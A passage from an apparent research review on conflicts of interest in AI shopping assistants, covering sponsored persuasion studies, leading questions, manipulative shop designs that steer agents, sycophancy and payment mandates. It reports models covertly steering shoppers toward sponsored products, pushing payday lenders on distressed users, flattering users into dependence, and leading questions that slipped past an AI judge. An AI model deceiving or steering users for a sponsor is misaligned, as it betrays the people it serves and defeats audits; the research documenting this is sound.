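The Marathon is clearly better for her. But suppose the assistant asks only whether she wants a light laptop. She truthfully says yes, and on lightness alone the Feather wins by 9 to 6. The Feather would be right for someone who gave lightness a weight above 4/7, or about 0.57, but the assistant can't tell from her answer whether she weights it that heavily.

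In a subtler version, the assistant asks whether a light laptop or a good webcam matters more to her, when both laptops have the same webcam. An honest assistant that had no idea what she wanted might treat every mix of weights for lightness, battery and webcam as equally likely. Each would then have an average weight of a third, and the Marathon would lead by 0.33 points. Once she says that lightness matters more than the webcam, the average weight for lightness rises to a half, the webcam's falls to a sixth, and the battery's stays at a third. The Feather then leads by 0.17 points. The sponsor can change the recommendation just by choosing the question, even though she answers truthfully and the assistant reasons correctly from her answer.

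This fits awkwardly into the four tiers because the question changes the assistant's estimate of what Nadia wants, without changing the facts or what she actually wants.

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested leading questions on simulated shoppers. In each of 40 cases, GPT-6 Sol asked the shopper one question about two products, and a separate recommender that wasn't told which product was sponsored then chose one. The recommender chose the sponsored product in 40 per cent of cases when GPT-6 Sol had neutral instructions, and in 70 per cent when GPT-6 Sol was instructed to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. The leading question made the result worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

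A milder incentive had no effect. GPT-6 Sol was told that the platform profited from one of the products, but was also told to be helpful. It still asked about both features that mattered in 39 of 40 cases, and the share of sponsored choices stayed at 40 per cent.

The simulation also shows how an audit could miss the problem. An AI judge read 20 of the conversations with leading questions and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although the shopper ended up clearly worse off in five of the conversations. When the judge assessed the questions separately, it noticed that none of the 20 sets covered the real trade-off. An auditor should therefore check what the assistant asked as well as what it recommended.

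Li invented the shoppers' preferences and built every product category from the same template, so the 30-point rise is weak evidence about real shops. The harm also appeared only when the questioner had explicit orders to mislead. The experiment shows that the method can work, and Li doesn't suggest that any company uses it.

### What happened when models were told to sell

The best evidence about real shoppers comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

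One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235b). In one of these groups, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. One of those three groups got a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the chatbot had to hide what it was doing.

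Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Participants could keep the book or take $1, and they chose again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the reveal |
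| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, told to persuade, with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving from search to chat made little difference, and the gap between 22.4 and 26.8 per cent could easily be chance. The instruction to persuade raised the share by 34 points over chat placement alone, so it apparently changed the choice of about one person in three.

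The models were following instructions, so the 61.2 per cent figure measures how well they can sell, not what shopping assistants do today. All five sold about equally well, which suggests that a company wouldn't need a special model to do this.

The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by making the alternatives sound less appealing. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they attached caveats to unsponsored books far more often. They rarely made things up. Sponsored sales were more common in conversations where the chatbot hedged more about the alternatives, but the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so they can't be sure that the hedging caused the sales. If it did, that would help explain why so few people noticed anything, because a lukewarm description can seem honest.

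Only 22.3 per cent of people in the open persuasion group and 14.6 per cent in the covert group noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which book the chatbot had pushed. When hiding its intent, the chatbot toned down its language and persuaded fewer people.

It is harder to say whether the persuasion hurt anyone. Between 30 and 39 per cent of people in each group kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no significant differences between groups, and most of them still kept it after the reveal. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots produced real conviction. But the software had chosen the sponsored books at random from those that matched the reader's request, so they were presumably about as good as the others and people had little to lose. A real sponsor may pay most to promote products that wouldn't sell on their merits. The study also involved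 only a single cheap book, so it can't show how people would fare when choosing a laptop or a loan.

### Why "Sponsored" labels did so little

Labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still help, because the standard errors allow for a true reduction of up to about 12 points, and the researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people. But even a 12-point reduction would leave sponsored choices near 49 per cent, far above the 27 per cent for a chatbot that only put sponsored books first.

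The label didn't change how the models wrote. They still praised the sponsored books and hedged about the rest, and some presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't realise it should affect how they read the chatbot's arguments. The reaction to the reveal supports this, because people who had seen labels throughout were just as likely to stop wanting their book as people who had seen none, as if they had learned something new.

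A shopper can use the label on a sponsored search result to skip that item. In a conversation, the payment can affect every sentence, including those about other products, and labeling the Feather as sponsored won't show Nadia that the Marathon deserved a longer description. In Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's terms, the label revealed the sponsor but left the influence mostly hidden. Protecting her would take something stronger, such as withholding the sponsor's identity from whatever writes the recommendation.

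### Advertising in assistants today

OpenAI says it keeps ads apart from ChatGPT's answers. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads run on separate systems from the chat model, the model can't see them by default, and advertisers can't shape, rank or alter its answers. People on the Free and Go plans see labelled ads below an answer, and OpenAI is also testing a format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. It doesn't place ads near conversations about health or politics.

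OpenAI matches ads in ChatGPT to the current conversation, and to past chats and memories if the user allows it. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the first US tests in February, said that the ad most relevant to the chat would come first. According to OpenAI's help page, advertisers' bids also affect the ranking.

If OpenAI keeps to this design, ChatGPT resembles the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first, which barely changed people's choices. But outsiders largely have to trust OpenAI to maintain the separation, and the money at stake is growing. The ads reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ads, which ran in 89 countries.

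OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of a newer ad format, Sponsored Agents, in September. A user who clicks on an ad can start talking to an agent that a business sponsors. The user chooses to talk to the agent, but it presumably exists to sell, so the results for labelled persuasion are a better guide to its effects than the results for placement.

Google puts ads closer to the answers. In a review of companies' published policies in May 2026, Qiu and Mei found that Google's search ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, within the AI Overviews at the top of its results. In October, Google extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and began showing them after follow-up questions in the US, promising to label them clearly, according to Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads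 appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, reports that rows of sponsored phones and phone cases followed two separate answers in one conversation in November. The Gemini app may also get ads. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, describes a Google DeepMind job advertisement that points to ads based on users' conversations, though this is weaker evidence than a launch would be.

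Meta may use what people tell Meta AI, its general chatbot, to choose the ads and posts they see on its other services. In May, Qiu and Mei found no official statement that companies could pay to appear in the chatbot's replies. Meta plans to take a cut of purchases made through Muse, which could create a conflict of interest even without ads.

Some companies have ruled out paid placement. Anthropic says that Claude will stay free of ads and that advertisers won't influence its answers. Perplexity says that advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products. It once sold sponsored follow-up questions, one of the few real cases of a company charging to influence where a conversation goes next. It has reportedly phased them out.

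### Models with a conflict of interest

Separation matters because many models will favour a sponsor with only slight encouragement. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in situations where the user and the company wanted different things. In one, the model was a booking assistant for a travel site sponsored by some airlines, and it could offer the user a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Most models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83 per cent of the time. When users asked for a particular unsponsored flight, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 94 per cent of the time.

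*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the expensive flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. In another test, models with instructions to promote payday lenders responded to a user in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both promoted the lenders in all 100 of their trials.

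The exact percentages are unstable. GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight in 45 per cent of the new trials, while the original results imply about 71 per cent. In an early attempt, Maier and colleagues gave the AI judge too little room to finish its reasoning, which alone cut the measured rate to 4.7 per cent. The broad finding has now held up in two sets of models, but all of them are older than those Dots uses.

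These results seem to conflict with Li's, where a mild incentive changed nothing. The newer model may explain the difference, or models may be more likely to favour a sponsor when they recommend a product than when they ask a question. Nobody has run the same model through both tests.

When the user asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, the open models' average rate of choosing the sponsored flight fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the two OpenAI models never chose it. Presumably it is hard to recommend a $1,300 flight directly below a table that lists a similar one at $600. This works only if the user suspects that she needs the table and the assistant includes every good option in it. A table would have helped Nadia if it had a row for battery life.

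### Do ordinary assistants try to sell?

Assistants seem to do little selling when their instructions don't include a sponsor. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, searched real conversations from 2023 to 2025 for first replies to people asking what to buy. Of 279 replies, 63 contained a recommending phrase such as "best option", and none contained a sales phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In a stricter sample of replies to 56 people who were plainly trying to buy something, 32 contained a qualification such as "it depends", and none contained a sales phrase.

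More recent answers from GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern. Sales phrases appeared in none of its answers to requests for a recommendation, and in about 10 per cent of its answers to questions that already mentioned buying or booking. Tannenbaum argues that a general assistant's tendency not to close sales is probably good for its users, and that shops should use separate sales agents.

Counting phrases like "add to cart" is a weak test of whether an assistant serves its user. The chatbot in the book experiment could steer a reader without them by describing one novel warmly and another flatly. The study didn't check whether the recommendations suited the buyers. Tannenbaum's firm also has commercial ties to Javo, a sales agent, so it has an interest in the conclusion that ordinary assistants can't sell.

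In a small experiment in the same paper, GPT-5 Nano answered five invented buyers, once as a general assistant and once as a sales representative. It proposed a concrete next step in all five replies as a sales representative, compared with two as a general assistant, but in each role it made a clear and correct choice of product in only three cases. One buyer expected to outgrow an office after six months. The sales representative recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower, while the general assistant explained the trade-off without choosing. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but the office example shows how a sales instruction can push advice away from what the buyer said.

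Companies still have a strong reason to want sales agents. In another company study that Tannenbaum cites, visitors who engaged with Javo were 21.6 per cent more likely to buy than those who talked to a general model with the same tools. The evidence on deployed assistants is therefore mildly reassuring about how they behave by default, but it gives little indication of how they would behave if a deployer wanted something else.

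### Flattery and dependence

A deployer also gains when people keep coming back, and an assistant can encourage that by agreeing with them. This influence can arise without anyone intending it, because developers train models partly on users' ratings and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

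Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of flattery by AI models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more eager to use it again, so a company that judged its assistant by how much people liked it would have considered the model a success.

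In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of more serious effects. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's view of reality, leave them with value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some, the assistant judged a partner's character after hearing one side of the story. In others, it wrote a whole personal message, which the user apparently sent word for word.

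The study assessed the potential for harm from transcripts alone, so it couldn't show what happened to users afterward. An assistant that held ten million conversations a day could have thousands of severe cases daily, even at a rate just under one in a thousand. Such cases became more common over the period studied. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, at least at the time.

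Gabriel and Manzini warned in 2024 that assistants could influence which goals people pursue, and said that the relationship shouldn't rest on emotional or material dependence. Material dependence may be more common among people who use delegates, though emotional dependence is the more familiar worry. After two years, Nadia's assistant might know her sizes, her passwords, her professors and how she likes to turn down invitations. If it started to favour its sponsors, she might put up with a fair amount of steering rather than teach all of that to a new assistant.

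Someone with little time may reasonably let an assistant handle all her routine shopping, and few people would miss choosing their own printer ink. Reliance matters more when a user hands over the choices through which she finds out what she wants. Nadia can let an assistant pick her laptop and still tell after a month whether the battery lasts. But if it has also been telling her for years which courses, friends and jobs suit her, she may have no independent view left to compare with its advice.

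## How do sellers and platforms sway an assistant that is trying to serve its user?

An assistant whose maker has no stake in a sale can still choose the wrong product, because a seller or platform arranged the page it chooses from. Suppose Nadia asks such an assistant for the laptop under $1,000 with the longest battery life, which is the Marathon. The shop earns more on the Feather, so it lists the Feather first, gives it a badge and leaves the Marathon on page four. The assistant may then choose the Feather, even though every price and specification on the site is correct.

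### A shop that works as designed

A shop that favours its own products treats an agent as it treats any other visitor, and its page contains nothing for a security filter to remove. This differs from an attack, in which someone tries to take over the agent, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a web page.

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) call a site "incentive-misaligned" when its own aims can favour a product other than the best one for the user. Misalignment depends on the purchase as well as the site. For example, a ranking that puts expensive laptops first does not harm a user whose best laptop is expensive.

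To measure the harm, they built nine working marketplaces modelled on real ones, including sites for holiday lodging, groceries, sneakers and freelance services. They invented the product and brand names so that agents couldn't rely on knowledge from training. Each of the 52 tasks gives the agent some firm requirements, such as a price limit, and some preferences, such as the lowest weight. Exactly one of about 70 products meets every requirement and is best on every preference. The agent searches, compares and checks out on its own.

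Every task comes in two versions with the same request, products and prices. The control version has no steering. The steered version uses eight common sales techniques to promote randomly chosen products, which never include the best one. Li and colleagues left out fake reviews, false discounts and invented shortages, so an agent that checks everything can always find the right product. The harm is the difference between two rates:

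harm = best-purchase rate without steering − best-purchase rate with steering

Across models from five families, the rate fell by 61.3 percentage points, from 78.6 to 17.3 per cent. The most robust of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol on its low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0 to 53.8 per cent. Most of the lost purchases went to the six products the shop was promoting, which agents bought in 1.3 per cent of control runs and 62.8 per cent of steered ones. The wrong purchases were rarely close to the best choice. In the steered version, they averaged about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the best product scores 1.

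Li and colleagues then tried the techniques one at a time, running GPT-5.6 Sol 60 times with each in the general store.

| Technique | What the shop does | Best-purchase rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Shows the products without steering | 100.0% |
| Sponsored placement | Puts labelled, promoted listings near the top | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking | Lists its favoured products first by default | 75.0% |
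| Drip pricing | Reveals the full price only on the product page | 83.3% |
| Defaults and bundles | Preselects add-ons or upgrades | 90.0% |
| Promotional framing | Adds discount badges and reference prices | 93.3% |
| Friction | Adds steps to reach other products or undo a default | 95.0% |
| Trust signals | Awards badges and displays some ratings more prominently | 96.7% |
| Scarcity and popularity | Points out low stock or high demand | 98.3% |
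| All eight | Combines everything above | 51.7% |

The techniques that control what the agent sees first did the most harm. The four weakest each harmed between one and four purchases in 60, which could be chance. All eight together did only somewhat more harm than sponsored placement alone, so the techniques probably exploit the same weaknesses.

The 17.3 per cent figure doesn't measure how often assistants make bad purchases in real shops. The researchers made the shop's interests conflict with the user's in every task, while the product a real shop favours will sometimes be the right choice. But real shops also use some of the dishonest techniques that the test left out, and they often have far more products. In a harder set of five tasks, each with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol on its high reasoning setting found the best product in 90.0 per cent of control runs but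 in none of its 50 attempts with steering.

Other tests suggest that agents share some human weaknesses. In *SusBench* (2025), which added manipulative designs to 55 real websites, agents and people both avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. Both resisted fake popularity claims more than 85 per cent of the time. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) tested three models of a newer kind that picks from a list of options without writing or reasoning. All three responded more strongly to a default than to a social cue.

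### How the agents went wrong

Li and colleagues read 200 runs to see where the agents went astray, and then tested each suspected weakness with an experiment.

The agents often stopped searching too early. In one experiment, researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else. Before the move, agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterward, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48, so the slot did more than get the product noticed. On the hard set, every failed run ended on page 1 of 88 with a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best. The best product was never on the first page in the control version either, so the model could evidently search further or use the filters when nothing was steering it.

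The agents also assumed priorities that the user hadn't stated. Li and colleagues asked for laptops that were light and had a long battery life, without saying which mattered more. In 45 of 50 runs, agents bought whichever of the laptops they had looked at was best on the preference mentioned first. When the researchers reversed the order, agents followed the new order in 41 of 50 runs. Some agents explained that the user wanted to prioritise whatever she had mentioned first. This happened partly because the agents stopped searching before they found the one laptop that was best on both counts, so they had to choose between the two preferences. People do often mention the most important thing first, but Nadia could get a different laptop by swapping two phrases, and a shop that highlights weight on every listing might have a similar effect.

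Finally, agents made their choices before confirming the facts. In 23 runs, an agent found the best product and then rejected it because it had misread or forgotten something, most often by confusing the list price with the price it would pay. Shops can exploit this by revealing costs late. When the search page showed the price of a product's basic version and only the product page gave the price of the version the user needed, GPT-5.6 Terra, a less capable model than Sol, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, always the one with the delayed price.

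### More reasoning, and a check before buying

More reasoning helped a lot in the general store. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7 per cent of steered runs on its low setting and 90.0 per cent on its high setting. GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7 to 50.0 per cent on the medium setting and did no better on the high one. Newer models also did better than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which hardly ever succeeded. *DECEPTICON* (2025), an earlier test of manipulative web designs, concluded that more capable models weren't necessarily more resistant, perhaps because the models of that time weren't good enough for the difference to show.

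On the hard set, though, the same model never succeeded, even at the same high reasoning setting. An agent that stops on page 1 sees only 24 laptops, and reasoning carefully about them doesn't help if the right one is on a later page.

Li and colleagues therefore gave agents a two-part procedure. Before browsing, the agent makes a fixed record of the user's requirements, preferences and any priorities she stated. Before buying, it can call a checking tool that requires it to show that it has covered the available products and that no missing or conflicting fact could change the choice. On the hard set, the procedure raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 0 to 80 per cent, or 12 of 15 runs. In the general store, it raised GPT-5.6 Terra from 11.7 to 66.7 per cent.

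Agents that were only instructed to do the same things did much worse, reaching 13.3 per cent on the hard set and 30.0 per cent in the store. These agents worked almost as long as those with the full procedure, so extra effort alone doesn't explain the procedure's gain. On the hard set, agents reached 66.7 per cent with only the checking tool and 6.7 per cent with only the written record. This makes sense because the main problem there was stopping too early.

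The procedure takes 2.6 times as long, which may be worthwhile when buying a laptop but not when buying toothpaste. The model must also be capable of following it. Qwen3.5-27B, a small model that people can run privately, rose only from 0 to 4.2 per cent. After training on examples from a stronger model, it reached 22.9 per cent. People who choose a small model to protect their privacy may therefore get an assistant that is easier for shops to steer.

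The newest models in these tests date from July 2026, and none came from Anthropic or Google. Nobody seems to have published CAVEAT results for later models, such as the GPT-6 family. The trend suggests that they would do better in the ordinary store, but they might not do well everywhere, since GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on the hard set.

### Why agents avoid "Sponsored" tags but buy sponsored products

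Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that a "Sponsored" tag makes agents less likely to buy a product. This seems to contradict CAVEAT, in which sponsored placement was the most effective technique.

They showed agents a page with eight products in two rows of four and asked them to choose a good one for a typical person. Over thousands of trials, they shuffled positions at random, varied prices and ratings, and attached tags to random products. This let them separate the effect of a tag from the effect of the position where it usually appears.

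A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the agents chose it. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 per cent of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose it about five times as often in the middle of the top row. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, which Claude largely ignored. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Neither did replacing the web page with a plain text list, so the cause isn't how the models process images.

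The table shows how adding a tag or moving the product would change the selection rate of a bottom-row product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sponsored" tag, same place | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Sponsored" tag and a move to the top row | about 25% | about 20% | about 11% |
| "Overall Pick" badge, same place | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

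Multiplying Allouah and colleagues' separate estimates gives the combined effect of the tag and the move to the top row. For Claude, the tag multiplies a product's odds by 0.87 and the top row multiplies them by 3.40, so together they roughly triple the odds, from 1:9 to about 3:9. For Gemini, the two effects nearly cancel out, so advertising to it would hardly be worth the money unless the ad also brought the product onto the first page.

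Requiring clearer labels would therefore do little to protect people who shop through agents. The agents already count a label against a product, but not by enough to offset the advantage of its better position.

The shop's "Overall Pick" badge strongly influenced agents in Allouah and colleagues' study, while badges hardly mattered in CAVEAT. The requests probably explain much of the difference. CAVEAT's agents had exact criteria, but Allouah and colleagues' agents had no stated preferences, so they relied on the shop's opinion. The badge had much less effect when Allouah and colleagues told agents to prioritise price, which suggests that shops have less influence when users say what they want.

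### The first seller to reply

In some markets, an agent asks several sellers for offers instead of reading a page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulates such a market. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor, questioned businesses' agents, and paid for one of the offers they received.

The customers' agents took the first offer between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and rarely took the third. In most cases, they chose the first offer 10 to 30 times as often as the third. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. A business facing such customers would gain more from replying faster than from improving what it sells.

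In this market, position in the search results had little effect on which business the stronger models chose. The effect was larger in the page experiments, but here there were only three identical businesses, and the agent could write to more than one before choosing. The advantage seems to have gone instead to whichever offer arrived first.

Customers did worse when their agents got longer lists of search results. With 100 results instead of 3, customers' total benefit (the value of what they bought minus the price) fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists led some of them to contact poorer matches and then accept those businesses' early offers. When the search returned only the three best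 matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

All of these models are more than a year old, and the newer models in CAVEAT are clearly better at resisting steering. But GPT-5.6 Sol still stopped on page 1, which is much the same mistake as accepting the first adequate offer.

### Asking a biased shop a different question

An agent can sometimes get better results from a biased shop by changing what it asks for. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett, 2026) gives an example from a well-known shopping site. A search for "headset" returned headphones at $24.99 to $39.95. Sorting by price put a charging cord at the top, and headphones didn't outnumber other accessories until the seventh page. Adding a maximum price of $19 worked better. The second result cost $21, but everything else on the first page was under $19.

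CAVEAT's shops are kinder in this respect, because their sorting and filters work as labelled.

A new query can help only if the shop would lose money by ignoring it. Suppose the shop earns an extra $2 commission if it lists the expensive headphones first, but annoying a customer costs it $5 in future sales. If she asks for the cheapest pair, ignoring her would lose the shop $3, so it does as she asks. If the extra commission were $6, the shop would gain $1 by ignoring her, so it would do so however she worded her request.

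Aryal and colleagues extend this to ranked lists. They measure bias as the number of places the shop wants to move a product from where the user wants it. For a broad class of cases, they prove that no query can influence a list of *k* products if the shop wants to move every one of them by at least *k* − 1.5 places. For a list of ten, that is 8.5 places, and a shop with that much bias is almost indifferent to what the user wants.

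With a smaller bias, an agent may gain by being vague. Suppose a user ranks four pairs of headphones A, B, C and D, and the shop shows a pair only if its expected place in her ranking is below 1.9, where 1 is best. If her agent reports the true order, the shop shows only A, since B is in place 2. If the agent says only that A and B are her top two, the shop expects each to be in place 1.5 on average and shows both. But if the agent exaggerates further by adding C to the group, the average is 2 and the shop shows nothing.

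The shop can also learn to expect this. If it suspects that customers who say $19 would pay $21, it may treat the limit loosely, as the site in the example seemed to, and then customers have a reason to say $17. Aryal and colleagues work out when this mutual adjustment reaches a stable point and how an agent could find a good query. Their method assumes that there is only one shop and that the agent and the shop know each other's incentives, but a real agent would have to estimate the shop's incentives from past searches. An agent that can compare several shops has a simpler defence, at least where shops allow it access.

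### When many buyers use the same model

Shoppers have different habits, so a sales trick that works on one person may fail on another, but if a million people use the same model, a trick that works on it may work for all of them. A seller can also run the model privately to find out what it tends to choose.

Allouah and colleagues had one AI rewrite a product's description to appeal to another, without inventing any features. A single rewrite made no significant difference three-quarters of the time, but the gains in the rest were often large, and one phone case gained 23.6 percentage points of market share. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the buyer's model. These gains may not last, since an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from products in the bottom row to those in the top row and changed which products it bought.

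*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a platform and six sellers that learned by trial and error how to profit from a buyer with such biases. The platform chose how much its ranking should depend on payment, and the sellers chose how heavily to optimise their descriptions and how much to bid for a good position. The platform and sellers never communicated. Consumers' benefit fell by 37.1 per cent when both sides learned and by 27.0 per cent when only the platform did. It rose by 9.6 per cent when only the sellers learned, because the better sellers could afford to optimise their descriptions more heavily and the ranking still rewarded quality.

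Competition law mostly targets coordination, and the simulation involved none. But Affonso's buyer was a formula that was based partly on Allouah and colleagues' measurements and could not adapt, so the simulation is better evidence of how the harm could arise than of how large it would be.

Shared preferences can cause trouble even when nobody exploits them. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 AI buyers each chose among 20 freight carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 76 per cent of requests went to the same carrier, more than it could serve. The crowding then eased somewhat because the popular carrier filled up and raised its price, and buyers tried others.

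Mixing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no clear effect, since all three favoured the same carrier on day one. Showing the agents how much capacity each carrier had left cut concentration by a third and doubled the buyers' surplus. A restaurant booking service could similarly show agents how many tables remain.

Shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often models get the same forecasting questions wrong. The correlation between errors was about 0.68 for two copies of one model and 0.40 for models from different families. If *n* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, together they are about as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. Ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models from different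 families to about 2.2. If the pattern also holds for shopping, Nadia would learn little by asking a second copy of her assistant to check its choice. A different company's model would be a somewhat better check.

Sellers can also change their prices once many customers have assistants. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which half the customers got an assistant that could cancel a preselected add-on. These customers saved $13.70 a day when sellers couldn't react. When sellers could, they raised their daily rates and cut their fees, and the savings fell to $8.70. Customers without assistants spent about $0.40 more a day, which is indistinguishable from zero, so there was no clear evidence that they paid for the other customers' savings.

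Language models played all the customers and were not very competent at it. Customers without an assistant sometimes failed to book a car and had to take taxis. More than two-fifths of the remaining saving came from assistants making sure that their users had a car.

The sellers could also use a cruder defence, which was to accept cancellations only by phone. Assistants then got the add-on cancelled in time in only 13 per cent of rentals, compared with 97 per cent normally. Few of Huang and Xiao's simulated sellers put obstacles in the way. Extra steps did little harm in CAVEAT, where an agent could complete them all in a browser.

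## Which limits on an assistant's actions work?

A delegate that recognizes every sales trick can still overspend, agree to terms its user would have refused, or report an unfinished job as done. Limits on its actions can contain this damage without improving the model. They apply at five points in a task: when the user sets the terms, when something is unclear, just before a binding step, when the delegate reports back, and when the user wants to undo a mistake. The table shows how each limit helps when a delegate misunderstands its user, is incompetent or serves someone else.

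| Control | Misunderstanding | Incompetence | Disloyalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the loss, but leaves room for steering within the limits |
| Questions | Main remedy | Help only if the delegate can tell that it is unsure | Little help, since a question can itself steer |
| Approval | Catches errors the user can see | Catches errors the user can see | Little help, since the delegate writes the summary |
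| Truthful report | Reveals a wrong purchase | Reveals an unfinished job | Helps if it includes the rejected options |
| Logs, reversal, revocation | Undo some mistakes | Undo some mistakes | Give an auditor evidence and let the user leave |

### Limits on money, time and type of action

A mandate is a recorded statement of what a delegate may do, within what limits and for how long. It works best when ordinary software can check it. For example, a program could check an order against "one laptop, at most $1,000, from either of these two shops, by Friday" and refuse any order that doesn't match, but no program could check an order against "buy me a good laptop".

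Each limit stops a different mistake. A price limit prevents one expensive mistake but not a series of cheap ones, so an assistant that shops repeatedly also needs a total budget. An expiry date stops it from buying something in May that its user needed in March. A limit on the type of action might let it fill a shopping basket but not start a subscription.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, sets technical rules for how delegates, shops and wallets exchange signed mandates. Google announced it in September 2025, and work on the standard continues in the FIDO Alliance, an industry group. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets a user limit the amount, the total budget, the recipient, the card or account, and how often the delegate may pay. The *Checkout Mandate* adds limits on shops and items.

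### One purchase, step by step

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of limited-edition gold sneakers in a women's size 9. The buyer is away when the delegate pays, so the purchase goes through these steps:

1. The delegate drafts two "open" mandates. One allows a single pair of these sneakers from one named shop, and the other allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop.
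2. A separate screen, run by ordinary software without a language model, shows her the terms. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. They expire after an hour, and only her delegate can use them.
3. The delegate fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of the order: one pair at $199, with 30-day returns.
4. The delegate signs two "closed" mandates for that exact order. Each contains a code computed from the order, which would no longer match if anyone changed it.
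5. Her wallet checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token. The shop checks the order against the mandate for the sneakers, and its payment processor checks the payment.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the user is present, she approves the exact order herself and doesn't need open mandates. A shop that can't tell whether an order fits her terms can send it back for her approval, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*.

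AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assumes that the delegate may misbehave. It requires ordinary code to carry out every check, even if the shop uses a language model to talk to customers. The delegate also can't reuse an open mandate for a second order unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed.

### What the signature proves

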